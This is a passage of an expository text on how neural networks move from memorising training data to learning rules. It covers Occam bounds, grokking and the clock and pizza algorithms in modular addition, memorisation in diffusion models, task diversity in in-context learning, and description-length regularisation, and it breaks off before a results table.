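In 1996, the computer scientist David Wolpert proved a no-free-lunch theorem that seems to make all of this pointless. For questions with two possible answers, every learner is right 50 percent of the time on unseen inputs, averaged over all the functions that could have produced the data.

The modular addition table shows why. Suppose all 113^12,769 tables are equally likely, and the learner has seen 12,000 of the entries. Each of the other 769 is still equally likely to be any of the 113 numbers. Even if x + y fits all 12,000, it is no more likely than any other guess to be right about the next one.

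Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, reply that real data don't look like a random draw from all possible tables. Almost all random data are incompressible, since at most one string of bits in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on a range of real datasets and added up the bits for the compressed network, its errors and the decompression program. For most datasets, the total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels.

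They also found that networks can benefit from this structure in kinds of data they weren't designed for. They arranged data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays as if they were pixels, then trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well, and a version of the Occam bound accounted for most of their accuracy. In another test, they had untrained language models with random parameters complete strings of ten bits. The models guessed correctly more than half the time on simple strings, although their accuracy over all possible strings must be exactly half.

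The reply is hardly needed for toy tasks, because the experimenter has put a short rule into the data. For text, it is an empirical observation, and it supports less than the Pythagoras argument requires, because surface correlations also make data compressible. One of Grünwald's examples is a random sequence of 10,000 bits with about four times as many zeros as ones. It can be compressed to around 7,200 bits, although the only thing to learn about it is how often each digit occurs.

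### Short in which language?

The 200-bit figure for the formula depends on using a programming language with multiplication and square roots. The same function could be much longer in another language. Grünwald answers with a theorem that, for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant, however much data there is. The choice of language therefore hardly matters when there is a lot of data. He concedes that with small samples it can determine which hypothesis is selected.

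ReLU networks show how much the choice can matter. To keep the error below half a thousandth for hypotenuses up to 14.142, they need a separate linear formula for each of about 67 ranges of triangle shapes. Each linear formula has two constants, so the full description takes roughly 2,000 bits and is shorter than the table only after about 145 triangles, compared with 15 for the Pythagorean formula. Each further decimal place of precision in the data requires about three times as many pieces, while the Pythagorean formula stays at 200 bits. For a learner that can only use straight pieces, the shortest description of a large, precise dataset is therefore always an approximation of the rule, though a closer one as the data become more precise.

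In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi goes further and argues that simplicity plays no part in the proof, which requires only that the learner search a small set. He describes a set of very long and complicated programs, selected by a formula involving prime numbers, and shows that the bound works just as well for them because there are so few. He is right about the proof, and one could even design a language in which these programs have the shortest names. But a small set is useful only if it contains a hypothesis that fits the data, and a set of arbitrary complicated programs almost certainly won't contain one for triangles. A preference for short formulas helps when short formulas fit the data, whether the data come from the world or from an experimenter.

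### When the shortcut is shorter than the rule

The Occam bound applies to new examples from the same source as the training data. On the hundred enlarged copies of the 3-4-5 triangle, multiplying the longer leg by 1.25 fits as well as √(a² + b²) and takes fewer symbols, so a learner that looks for the shortest description will choose it. This shortcut fails on right triangles of other shapes, but that doesn't contradict the bound, which doesn't cover them.

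Yang, Li and colleagues trained small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with single-digit answers. One model had access to all the previous steps of the calculation, including those irrelevant to the current subproblem, while another had access only to that subproblem. Both were almost always right on calculations no longer than those in training. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times the maximum training length, the model with access to all the steps dropped to 14 percent accuracy, while the other reached 99.6 percent.

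Both models had the same architecture, and a model that sees every step could in principle ignore the irrelevant ones. The paper's explanation is that the full record contains patterns that are easier to use than the calculation, such as a value from an earlier step that happens to equal the answer. More training data of the same kind wouldn't remove such a pattern.

### Short rules that are hard to find

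Even when the rule is the shortest description of the data, a learner still has to find it. No program can find the shortest description of every possible dataset, and Kearns and Vazirani note that the search is often too slow even for restricted types of hypotheses. In some cases, a learner can search faster by accepting a hypothesis that is nearly the shortest. For rules that depend on only a few of many yes-or-no properties, Kearns and Vazirani describe a fast method that repeatedly adds the condition that excludes the most remaining counterexamples. The resulting hypothesis is only moderately longer than the shortest possible one.

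No such gradual method works for parity. Suppose each input has 100 bits, and the answer is 1 if the number of ones in a hidden selection of 50 positions is odd, and 0 if it is even. The rule can be described in 100 bits, one for each position to record whether it is in the selection. With ε = δ = 0.01, the Occam bound is about 7,400 examples. But 107 are enough, because a wrong selection gives the right answer for exactly half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining candidates.

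There are 2^100 possible selections, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. An algorithm designed for parity can solve the problem almost at once by treating the examples as a system of equations. Neural network training has no such method and has to improve its guess in small steps. But a guess that includes 49 of the 50 positions is right for half of all inputs, which is no better than chance.

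## How a network goes from a table to a rule in modular addition

Modular addition also has a short rule, and unlike the rule for parity, small training steps can find it. But networks often find it long after they have memorised their training examples, so researchers can watch the rule replace the memorised answers.

### Generalisation long after memorisation

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to complete tables for operations such as a + b modulo 97, using part of each table for training and the rest for testing. The networks received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate that 8 follows 7 or that 0 follows 96. They could learn how the numbers relate only from the answers in the table.

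The best-known run used division modulo 97, where a divided by b is the number that gives a when multiplied by b. The network trained on half the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half until step 100,000, and took almost a million steps to get nearly all of it right. For much of that time, the loss on the held-out half was rising. Someone who stopped the run after 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise. Power and colleagues called this late generalisation "grokking".

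### Adding numbers as angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what a network computes after grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised those pairs quickly. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other 70 percent rose to nearly 100 percent.

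The network had learned to place the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because a full turn of the clock doesn't count. In the same way, the network represents a number a by the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With w = 2πk/p, the computation has four steps:

1. Look up the cosine and sine of wa and wb.
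2. Combine them with the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. Add up the scores for several frequencies. The answer with the highest total is the output.

When p = 5 and k = 1, each number is 72° further round the circle than the one before, so a = 3 is at 216° and b = 4 is at 288°. The first identity gives (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, and the second gives 0.588. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the position of 2.

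| Answer c | Angle between a + b and c | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 144° | −0.809 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0° | 1 |
| 3 | 72° | 0.309 |
| 4 | 144° | −0.809 |

With p = 113, one frequency would barely separate the answers, since the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong one scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.59, because an answer close to the right one on one circle is further from it on others.

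The network still contains a small table of each number's position on each circle, but this table has 113 entries instead of 12,769. Trigonometric identities connect the entries.

### Removing frequencies

A formula can match a network's outputs even if the network computes them in a different way. Nanda and colleagues therefore broke down the network's scores into waves of different frequencies, removed some of the waves, and measured the loss again. The loss became much larger when they removed any one of the five key frequencies, but fell by 70 percent when they removed all the others, so the other waves were only adding noise.

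They also tested the network's layer of 512 ReLU neurons. For 433 of these, a simple formula with a single frequency accounted for most of the activity. Replacing the activity of all 433 with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 percent. When the researchers removed from the layer only the ten components that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

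### What happens during the plateau

Once they knew the key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for them in earlier versions of the network. They defined two measures of progress. The restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the key frequencies in the scores. The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after removing the key frequencies, so it is low while the network relies on memorisation.

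For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised. The excluded loss fell together with the training loss, which means the network was not using the key frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the training and test losses were flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the network was gradually coming to depend on the trigonometric computation even for examples it had already memorised. The test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the rest of the memorised solution disappeared.

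Researchers can compute these measures only after training, because the calculation requires the frequencies of the finished network. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that progress measures are typically derived after training. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the sudden drop will come.

### Why smaller weights favour the rule

The memorised solution and the rule both fit the training examples, so the errors on those examples can't explain the switch. Nanda and colleagues' networks made it only when training included weight decay, a penalty that keeps shrinking the parameters, or some other measure against overfitting. With weight decay, training minimises

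log loss + (α/2) × (sum of the squared parameters)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The previous section noted that ordinary training doesn't count the cost of describing the model. Weight decay adds a cost for the model, though it depends on the size of the parameters and not on the number of bits.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the switch by comparing how large the parameters must be for each solution. Once the network gets every training answer right, it can still lower the log loss a little by giving the right answers higher scores. Higher scores require larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation, and Varma and colleagues call one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same scores with smaller parameters. Strengthening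 the more efficient circuit and weakening the other lowers the sum of the log loss and the weight-decay penalty.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it needs larger parameters as the training set grows, while the rule already covers new examples. For very small training sets, memorising should therefore be more efficient, just as listing the hypotenuses took fewer bits than the formula for up to 14 triangles. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on so much data that they used almost only the trigonometric computation. Only the memorising networks needed larger parameters as the number of examples grew.

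Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that has learned the rule should lose it if training continues on a small enough part of the table, even though the rule still gives every answer in that part. They trained networks on the full table for p = 113 and then continued on smaller subsets. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the rest of the table fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero, which they called "ungrokking". This size did not depend on the strength of weight decay. They also expected that the two circuits might coexist when they were about equally efficient. Of 200 networks trained from scratch on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, at least six ended up with intermediate test accuracy, including one with 83 percent.

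Efficiency explains why the rule replaces the table, but the delay occurs only if the rule also develops more slowly. In a simulation where both circuits developed at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss. Varma and colleagues don't know why the rule develops more slowly.

Their account is also incomplete because grokking can happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' best-known run. Varma and colleagues speculate that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker tendency towards efficient circuits, which would fit the fact that grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker. The ungrokking result is still strong evidence that efficiency matters when weight decay is present.

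The delay alone is weak evidence that a network has found a rule. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had already traced grokking to the size of the weights, producing it with images, language and molecules and eliminating it in arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, where the model has no circuits to switch between. For modular addition, the evidence for a rule comes from the frequency tests.

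Weight decay can also determine whether a network learns exceptions to the rule. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), Wang, Yao and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the training answers with random numbers. Without weight decay, the network memorised all the training answers and got no held-out answers right. With weight decay of 0.0001, it was almost perfect on the held-out pairs and also reproduced the wrong training answers, so it had learned both the rule and the exceptions. At 0.0005 it learned the rule but not the wrong answers, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

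### How long the delay lasts

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a formula for the delay. They reason that weight decay has to shrink the parameters from the size they have after memorisation to the size that the rule requires. If V is the sum of the squared parameters and shrinks by a fraction γ at each step, then up to a constant factor

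delay ≈ (1/γ) × ln(V after memorising / V after generalising)

For γ = 0.001 and a tenfold reduction in V, this is about 2,300 steps. In the simplest case, γ is the strength of weight decay times the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.

They tested the formula in 293 training runs. The table shows part of a series on addition modulo 97, with ten runs at each strength of weight decay:

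| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Average step of generalisation | V after memorising | V at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | – | 14,686 | 11,877 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 | 13,419 | 1,942 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 | 10,272 | 970 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 | 2,648 | 266 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 | 599 | 602 |
| 5 | 0 | – | – | 232 |

With weak weight decay, V hardly shrank in the 15,000 steps available. With very strong weight decay, the parameters never became large enough for the usual memorised solution, so there was no gap to close. In between, the formula is a fair approximation. The delay multiplied by the weight decay and divided by the logarithm should be constant, but it falls from 625 at a weight decay of 0.1 to 434 at a weight decay of 1. A method based on the formula, applied at the moment of memorisation, predicts the delay with an average error of about 35 percent.

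According to the theory, a delay can occur only if the memorised solution has larger parameters than the generalising one. Truong and colleagues tested this on sparse parity, a parity problem whose answer depends on only a few positions. V was larger at the end of training than when the network first fitted the examples, and in all 15 runs the network generalised with no delay. This supports the theory, but networks can grok on sparse parity, as they did in a 2023 experiment by William Merrill's group that Varma and colleagues cite. The delay must therefore also depend on the training setup.

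Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, using an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays. They classified each result as memorising, grokking, forgetting or failing to fit. When the product of learning rate and weight decay was small, the networks were still memorising after 24,000 steps. Grokking occurred in a region of larger values, and began at a step roughly inversely proportional to the product. When weight decay was too strong, the networks could not fit even the training examples. A set of 1,890 transformers showed a similar pattern.

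Their explanation concerns the small errors that weight decay leaves behind after the network has fitted the examples. They break the correct outputs down into waves. For each wave, the missing fraction is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the suitably scaled weight decay and Λ measures how strongly training can currently change the output along that wave. If Λ is 98 times λ, 2 percent of the wave is missing, but if Λ is only twice λ, half of it is. The missing part continues to drive learning, which increases Λ for the waves that the rule needs. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, wave patterns did keep getting clearer after training accuracy had stopped rising. But the timing alone doesn't confirm this mechanism. Pracher and colleagues point out that linear models, which can't learn new features, have delays that depend on learning rate and weight decay in the same way.

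### Why the network learns waves

Wang and colleagues show how the waves can come from the training data, even though the examples contain no angles. In the table's row for a given a, each b is paired with the number a places after it, so the rows are shifted copies of one another. Shifting a wave changes its phase, the position of its peaks, but not its frequency. In the equations for early training, each frequency therefore grows almost independently of the others.

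He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied which frequency each neuron ends up with. They trained networks of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, where there are 11 possible frequencies. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11. A frequency grows faster the stronger it is, and also if its phase in the neuron's output weights is already twice its phase in the input weights. A small initial advantage is therefore enough for one frequency to dominate the neuron. He and colleagues compare the random starting values to lottery tickets.

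They also found that memorisation overlaps with learning the rule more than the comparison with a table suggests. When they trained on only 75 percent of the pairs, the frequencies were already growing while the network memorised, which produced a distorted version of the wave solution. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies from each neuron. Truong and colleagues similarly found that, before their networks generalised, only about 12 percent of the output's strength was outside the frequencies that the finished networks used. They calculate that this figure would be at least 78 percent for a random lookup table.

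### The clock and the pizza

Networks can also solve modular addition with a different computation. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two network designs on addition modulo 59. The first was an ordinary transformer, whose attention mechanism calculates from the input how much weight to give each symbol, which lets it multiply one input by another. This network learned the computation that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. The second design, whose attention was fixed and so couldn't multiply inputs, learned what they call the pizza algorithm.

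The pizza algorithm takes the points for a and b on the circle and finds the point halfway between them. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the circle, and the network has to determine which slices the midpoint is in. This requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score of an answer c is

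|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is smaller when a and b are farther apart, because their midpoint is closer to the centre, where the slices are narrow. For 3 and 4 modulo 5, the first factor is 0.809, so the right answer scores 0.809 instead of 1. For 1 and 3, the right answer scores only 0.309. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, which belongs to no slice.

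Zhong and colleagues could tell the algorithms apart by this dependence on a − b. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75 percent. With only one circle left, the network's accuracy was 32.8 percent. A single pizza fails on some inputs, so it is not a rule in the sense used here, but the full network was right on every pair because its circles are weak on different pairs.

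He and colleagues calculated how much of the weakness remains when a network uses all frequencies equally. Their formula is for neurons that square their input, and it contains a closely related factor, cos²(w(a − b)/2). When a and b are different, the total score, apart from a common multiplier, is p/2 − 1 for the right answer, p/4 − 1 for 2a and 2b modulo p, and −1 for all other numbers. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the right answer, 2, scores 1.5, while 1 and 3 score 0.25 because they equal 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 modulo 5. The errors don't cancel completely, but the right answer always has the highest score.

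Zhong and colleagues adjusted how much attention could vary with the input and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms. More flexible attention led to the clock, and wider networks needed more flexibility before they switched to it. Many networks used neither algorithm. By a strict criterion, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6 to 12 percent of networks with two to four layers. The others used arrangements such as lines and three-dimensional curves, which nobody had yet analysed in detail. So the clean trigonometric solution is one of several that training can produce, even for a task this simple.

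Whether the clock and the pizza are different also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions. In one of Zhong and colleagues' pizza networks, for example, a group of neurons with frequency 15 gives high scores to answers about four apart, since 59/15 is 3.93. Other groups have different spacings, and only the right answer gets a high score from all of them, a pattern that clock networks also show.

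### The same algorithm in more or fewer neurons

Networks that have learned the same algorithm can also spread it over different numbers of neurons. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, showed that this depends on what they call the learning rule, meaning the way training calculates a correction for each neuron and turns it into a change in the weights. (This is a rule for training the network, not the rule that the network learns.)

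They trained networks on addition modulo 31 and looked at the first hidden layer, which has 256 neurons. To count how many of these the computation used, they measured the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated

(Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²

The number of neurons the network effectively uses can be measured from their outgoing weights. The measure is 256 if all the neurons have equally large outgoing weights and 1 if only one neuron has any. In a network trained with backpropagation and the common optimiser Adam, it was about 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. The computation was spread almost evenly over the layer when the network first fitted its training examples, and it became concentrated during the delay before generalisation.

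Weight decay was removing the weights of neurons that received small corrections. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the corrections to the same size for every neuron, the count rose to about 254. The network still used the trigonometric computation, but its average test accuracy fell from 99.8 to 97.6 percent.

The spread-out networks were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. The concentrated networks could still work with more neurons removed if the researchers chose which ones. They also learned subtraction about twice as fast afterwards, mostly by using neurons that had been unused.

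## What decides whether training finds the rule

In modular addition, the memorised table and the rule fit the training examples equally well, so weight decay can determine which one the network learns. In many other tasks, memorising fits the training data better than the rule does. For example, a network that generates images can keep lowering its loss by storing its training images, even after it has learned the rule they all follow.

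### Harder rules and larger datasets

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, measured how long networks take to learn a rule and how long they take to start copying their training data. Their images are 6 by 6 grids of black or white pixels. The 36 pixels form groups of G, and an image is valid if every group contains an even number of black pixels. With G = 3, a random image has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being valid, because each of its twelve groups has a one-in-two chance of containing an even number of black pixels.

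Most of the networks were diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and generate images by starting with pure noise and cleaning it up in steps. In the main experiments, each network trained on 4,096 valid images for a million steps, without weight decay. The researchers periodically had it generate images. They considered the rule learned when more than 90 percent of these were valid, and considered memorisation to have begun when more than 10 percent were exact copies of training images.

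The networks learned the rule after about 1,000 steps for groups of two, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. They learned it only some of the time for groups of six, and never for groups of nine or more. A larger network with twelve layers also failed. This is consistent with parity being hard to learn in small steps.

The difficulty depends on more than the number of pixels in the rule. Another rule required an exact number of black pixels in the whole image, which involves all 36 pixels at once, but the networks learned it about as fast as parity in groups of two. Wang and colleagues point out that a count adds a separate contribution from each pixel, whereas parity multiplies all the pixels of a group together.

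Memorisation followed a different schedule. It began after about

35 × N^1.14

steps, where N is the number of training images. The rule made almost no difference to this time, and neither did whether the network had learned it. For groups of six, the formula explains why the networks needed a large enough training set:

| Training images | Step at which memorisation should begin | Rule for groups of six |
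|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 95,000 | not learned |
| 2,048 | 208,000 | not learned |
| 4,096 | 459,000 | learned, but not reliably |
| 8,192 | 1.0 million | learned |
| 16,384 | 2.2 million | learned |

Adding images didn't make the networks learn the rule sooner. For groups of two and three, learning it took the same time with 1,024 images as with 65,536, and for groups of four and six it took slightly longer with more images. A larger training set helped only by postponing memorisation. In the Occam bound, by contrast, more examples help by ruling out wrong hypotheses. Larger networks learned the rule sooner but also memorised sooner, so the time between the two wasn't necessarily longer.

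Description length shows why continued training leads to memorisation. With groups of three, there are 2^24 valid images. A model that has learned only the rule must assign them all equal probability, so it needs 24 bits to encode each training image. A model that has memorised the 4,096 training images needs only 12 bits per image. Diffusion models minimise a different loss, but a model that minimises it exactly also reproduces the training set.

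The calculation applies directly to a second kind of network in the study, a GPT-style transformer that predicts pixels one at a time. Like the diffusion models, it learned the rule and then memorised the training images, but it did so much faster. Memorisation began after about 2.1 × N^0.97 steps for N training images, or 6,700 steps for 4,096 images. Within a few thousand more steps, the network produced only copies.

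Stopping training early can therefore leave a network that has only memorised in modular addition, but in this task it can preserve a network that has learned the rule and hasn't yet begun to copy.

### New images from familiar groups

Wang and colleagues also examined the groups separately. For groups of up to twelve pixels, most of the valid groups the networks generated had already appeared in the training images. The new images were mostly new combinations of old groups, which the researchers call "combinatorial creativity".

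This doesn't show that the networks failed to learn parity, because there was almost nothing new to generate for groups of this size. Three pixels have four valid patterns, and all four occur many times in the training images. Twelve pixels have 2,048 valid patterns, and the 4,096 training images contain 12,288 such groups, so we would expect only about five patterns to be missing. Groups of 18 are a better test, since the training images contain only about 6 percent of their 131,072 valid patterns. At that size, the new groups were valid about half the time, as they would be by chance.

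The experiment shows that the networks learned which patterns are allowed and that any allowed pattern can appear next to any other. It can't show whether they check a group by calculating its parity or by looking it up in a list. For groups of three, a list of four patterns is about as short as the calculation, so the difference hardly matters. For groups of six, the list has 32 patterns, and it doubles with each additional pixel.

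### Few tasks or many

A network can also memorise whole tasks instead of single examples. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 examples. Each example consists of an input x, which is a list of eight numbers, and an answer

y = w · x + noise

where w is another list of eight numbers. All the examples in a sequence share the same w, but other sequences can have a different one. The network has to work out w from the earlier examples in the sequence, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. Each w counts as one task, and Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different tasks in the training data.

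The best strategy for the training tasks is to store them all and compare each with the examples. The estimate of w is then an average of the stored tasks, in which task i has a weight proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the sum of its squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The best strategy for arbitrary tasks is ridge regression, which stores no tasks and calculates w from the examples. If x and w are single numbers, the estimate is

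w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose σ² is 0.25 and the training tasks had slopes of −1, 1 and 2. A new sequence comes from a task with a slope of 3 and begins with the points (1, 3) and (2, 6). The memorising strategy puts almost all its weight on 2, the nearest stored slope, and predicts 6 for x = 3. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 2.86 and predicts 8.57, much closer to the true value of 9. But if the sequence comes from a familiar task and begins with (1, 2) and (2, 4), the memorising strategy estimates the slope as almost exactly 2, while ridge regression estimates 1.90. The training data contain only familiar tasks, so memorising gives the lower training loss.

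With up to about 64 tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising strategy and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks they moved towards ridge regression, and with 32,768 they were about as good as ridge regression on tasks they had never seen. The effect of training on more sequences per task reversed at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Just below the threshold, it made the transformers more like the memorising strategy, while above it they became more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have lowered their training loss.

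Raventós and colleagues tested whether the results could be explained by the networks storing the many training tasks imprecisely. They compared the networks with a version of the memorising strategy in which the stored tasks are blurred by the best possible amount, and the networks did better on new tasks. The threshold also only about doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of w, from 8 to 16 to 32, whereas a stored collection would have to grow exponentially with that length to cover the possible tasks equally well.

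Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made the predictions less accurate. In small networks, more layers or wider internal representations raised the threshold.

### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain such results as a trade-off between how well a strategy fits and how complex it is. They trained transformers on the regression task and two others. In one of these, the network has to predict the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the sequence of colours drawn so far. It can compare the draws with urns it memorised in training, or it can estimate the proportions from the draws alone.

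They model the network's prediction as a weighted average of a memorising and a generalising strategy. The logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β)

Here N is the amount of training, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's training loss is than the generalising strategy's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising strategies in bits. The researchers estimated these by compressing the code and data for each strategy, and fitted α, β and γ to the networks' predictions.

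Early in training, the complexity term is larger and the network generalises. As N grows, the memorising strategy's lower loss eventually outweighs its complexity, and the network switches to memorising. With an intermediate number of tasks, networks do learn to handle new tasks and later lose the ability. Additional tasks delay the switch because they make the memorising strategy more complex, and the delay grows faster than the number of tasks. The formula has only three fitted constants, and its weights correlated at 0.98 or higher with the networks' measured behaviour in all three settings. Wider networks memorised more, which the formula reproduces with a smaller β, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity.

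The two groups disagree about what happens when there are very many tasks. Raventós and colleagues found that training small networks four times as long didn't move the threshold, and they concluded that networks above it learn in a fundamentally different way. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks drift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. On their account, the threshold is just the number of tasks at which the switch to memorising takes longer than the experiment.

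The drift in the urn task doesn't prove that the same would happen in regression. Wurgaft and colleagues also note that the switch might never happen if there are so many tasks that both strategies make nearly the same predictions. In either case, the advice for a training run of limited length is to add different tasks rather than more examples of the same ones.

### The bias towards simple functions

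The complexity term is based on the assumption that networks are biased toward simple solutions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this for functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so a learner that was equally likely to pick any function that fit the training examples would almost always pick a complex one.

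Mingard and colleagues estimated how likely a network is to express each function before it sees any data, then combined this with how well each function fits the data. The result accurately predicted which functions networks found when trained with gradient descent. For structured data, the networks' bias towards simple functions exactly cancelled the growing number of complex ones, because each additional bit of complexity doubles the number of functions but halves the probability of each.

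The description-length argument depends on this preference but can't establish it. The preference is a property of particular networks, however, and Mingard and colleagues could change it by changing the architecture's settings.

A preference for simple functions can also make a network less likely to learn the rule. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which several features each predicted the answer. In one dataset, a single straight cut along one feature separated the classes. Along each of the other features, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took several cuts. The networks relied only on the feature with the single cut. Scrambling it reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the others made no difference.

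The networks were able to learn the five bands. In another dataset, where the alternatives had seven bands, they relied on the five-band feature and ignored the rest. Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in large image-recognition networks, which used only the digit in pictures that combined a handwritten digit and a photograph. Adding more of the complex features didn't help, and neither did weight penalties. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later defined the bias precisely for networks with one hidden layer and established that these networks have it.

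Training is biased towards the simplest function that fits the data, which for the hundred similar triangles would be the 1.25 shortcut. Whether the simplest function is the rule depends only on the data.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if a very small network seems to solve a problem that has resisted solution for decades, such as recognising objects in pictures, it has probably found a shortcut. The paper proposes deliberately training such a network to detect whether a dataset contains a shortcut. A simple solution is suspicious only when there are other reasons to think the problem is hard. It would not be suspicious for triangles, because the true rule is very simple.

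### Penalties on large weights and on long descriptions

An experimenter can add a penalty to the loss instead of relying on a network's own bias. The L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, as in weight decay, and the L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of their absolute values. Under either penalty, a network counts as simpler when its parameters are smaller.

*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) tested these penalties on strings such as aaabbb, in which a run of a's is followed by the same number of b's. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the next. After the first b, it can predict every symbol correctly if it has counted the a's.

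Researchers built a network by hand that predicts where a string of a's followed by the same number of b's will end, however long the string is. It is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory whose contents it can keep or change at each step. The number stored in memory goes up by one for every a and down by one for every b. The researchers then trained networks of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best one was trained on strings with at most 21 a's and was right for strings with up to 72. With 73 a's, it predicted that the string would end one b too early, because its memory had lost part of the count.

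A count leaks when the network multiplies it at each step by a number slightly below 1. This number is

1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z depends on the parameters. For z = 4 it is 0.982, so after 73 steps only 27 percent of an early count remains. To count reliably, the network needs a much larger z, and Lan and colleagues set the relevant parameters of their hand-built network to 127. The L2 penalty charges 127², or 16,129, for each of these. At the weakest setting they tested, the lowest loss near the hand-built network was about 37,000. Near the best trained network, it was 42.

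A description-length penalty counts the bits needed to write down each parameter. Lan and colleagues express a parameter as a fraction and encode its sign, numerator and denominator. The number 127 takes 19 bits, while 0.02234, or 1,117/50,000, takes 57 bits, although its square is only 0.0005. This penalty reversed the ranking, with the hand-built network scoring about 3,900 and the trained one about 5,900 (lower is better). The hand-built network also had the lowest loss in the part of its neighbourhood that the researchers explored.

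Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, extended the comparison to six artificial languages. One is a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep". For each language, they started with a network that was already perfect and let a search look for networks with a lower loss. The number of bits changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it. They used an evolutionary search instead, which changes parameters at random and keeps the better networks. The table shows by how many percent the resulting networks' test loss exceeded the theoretical optimum:

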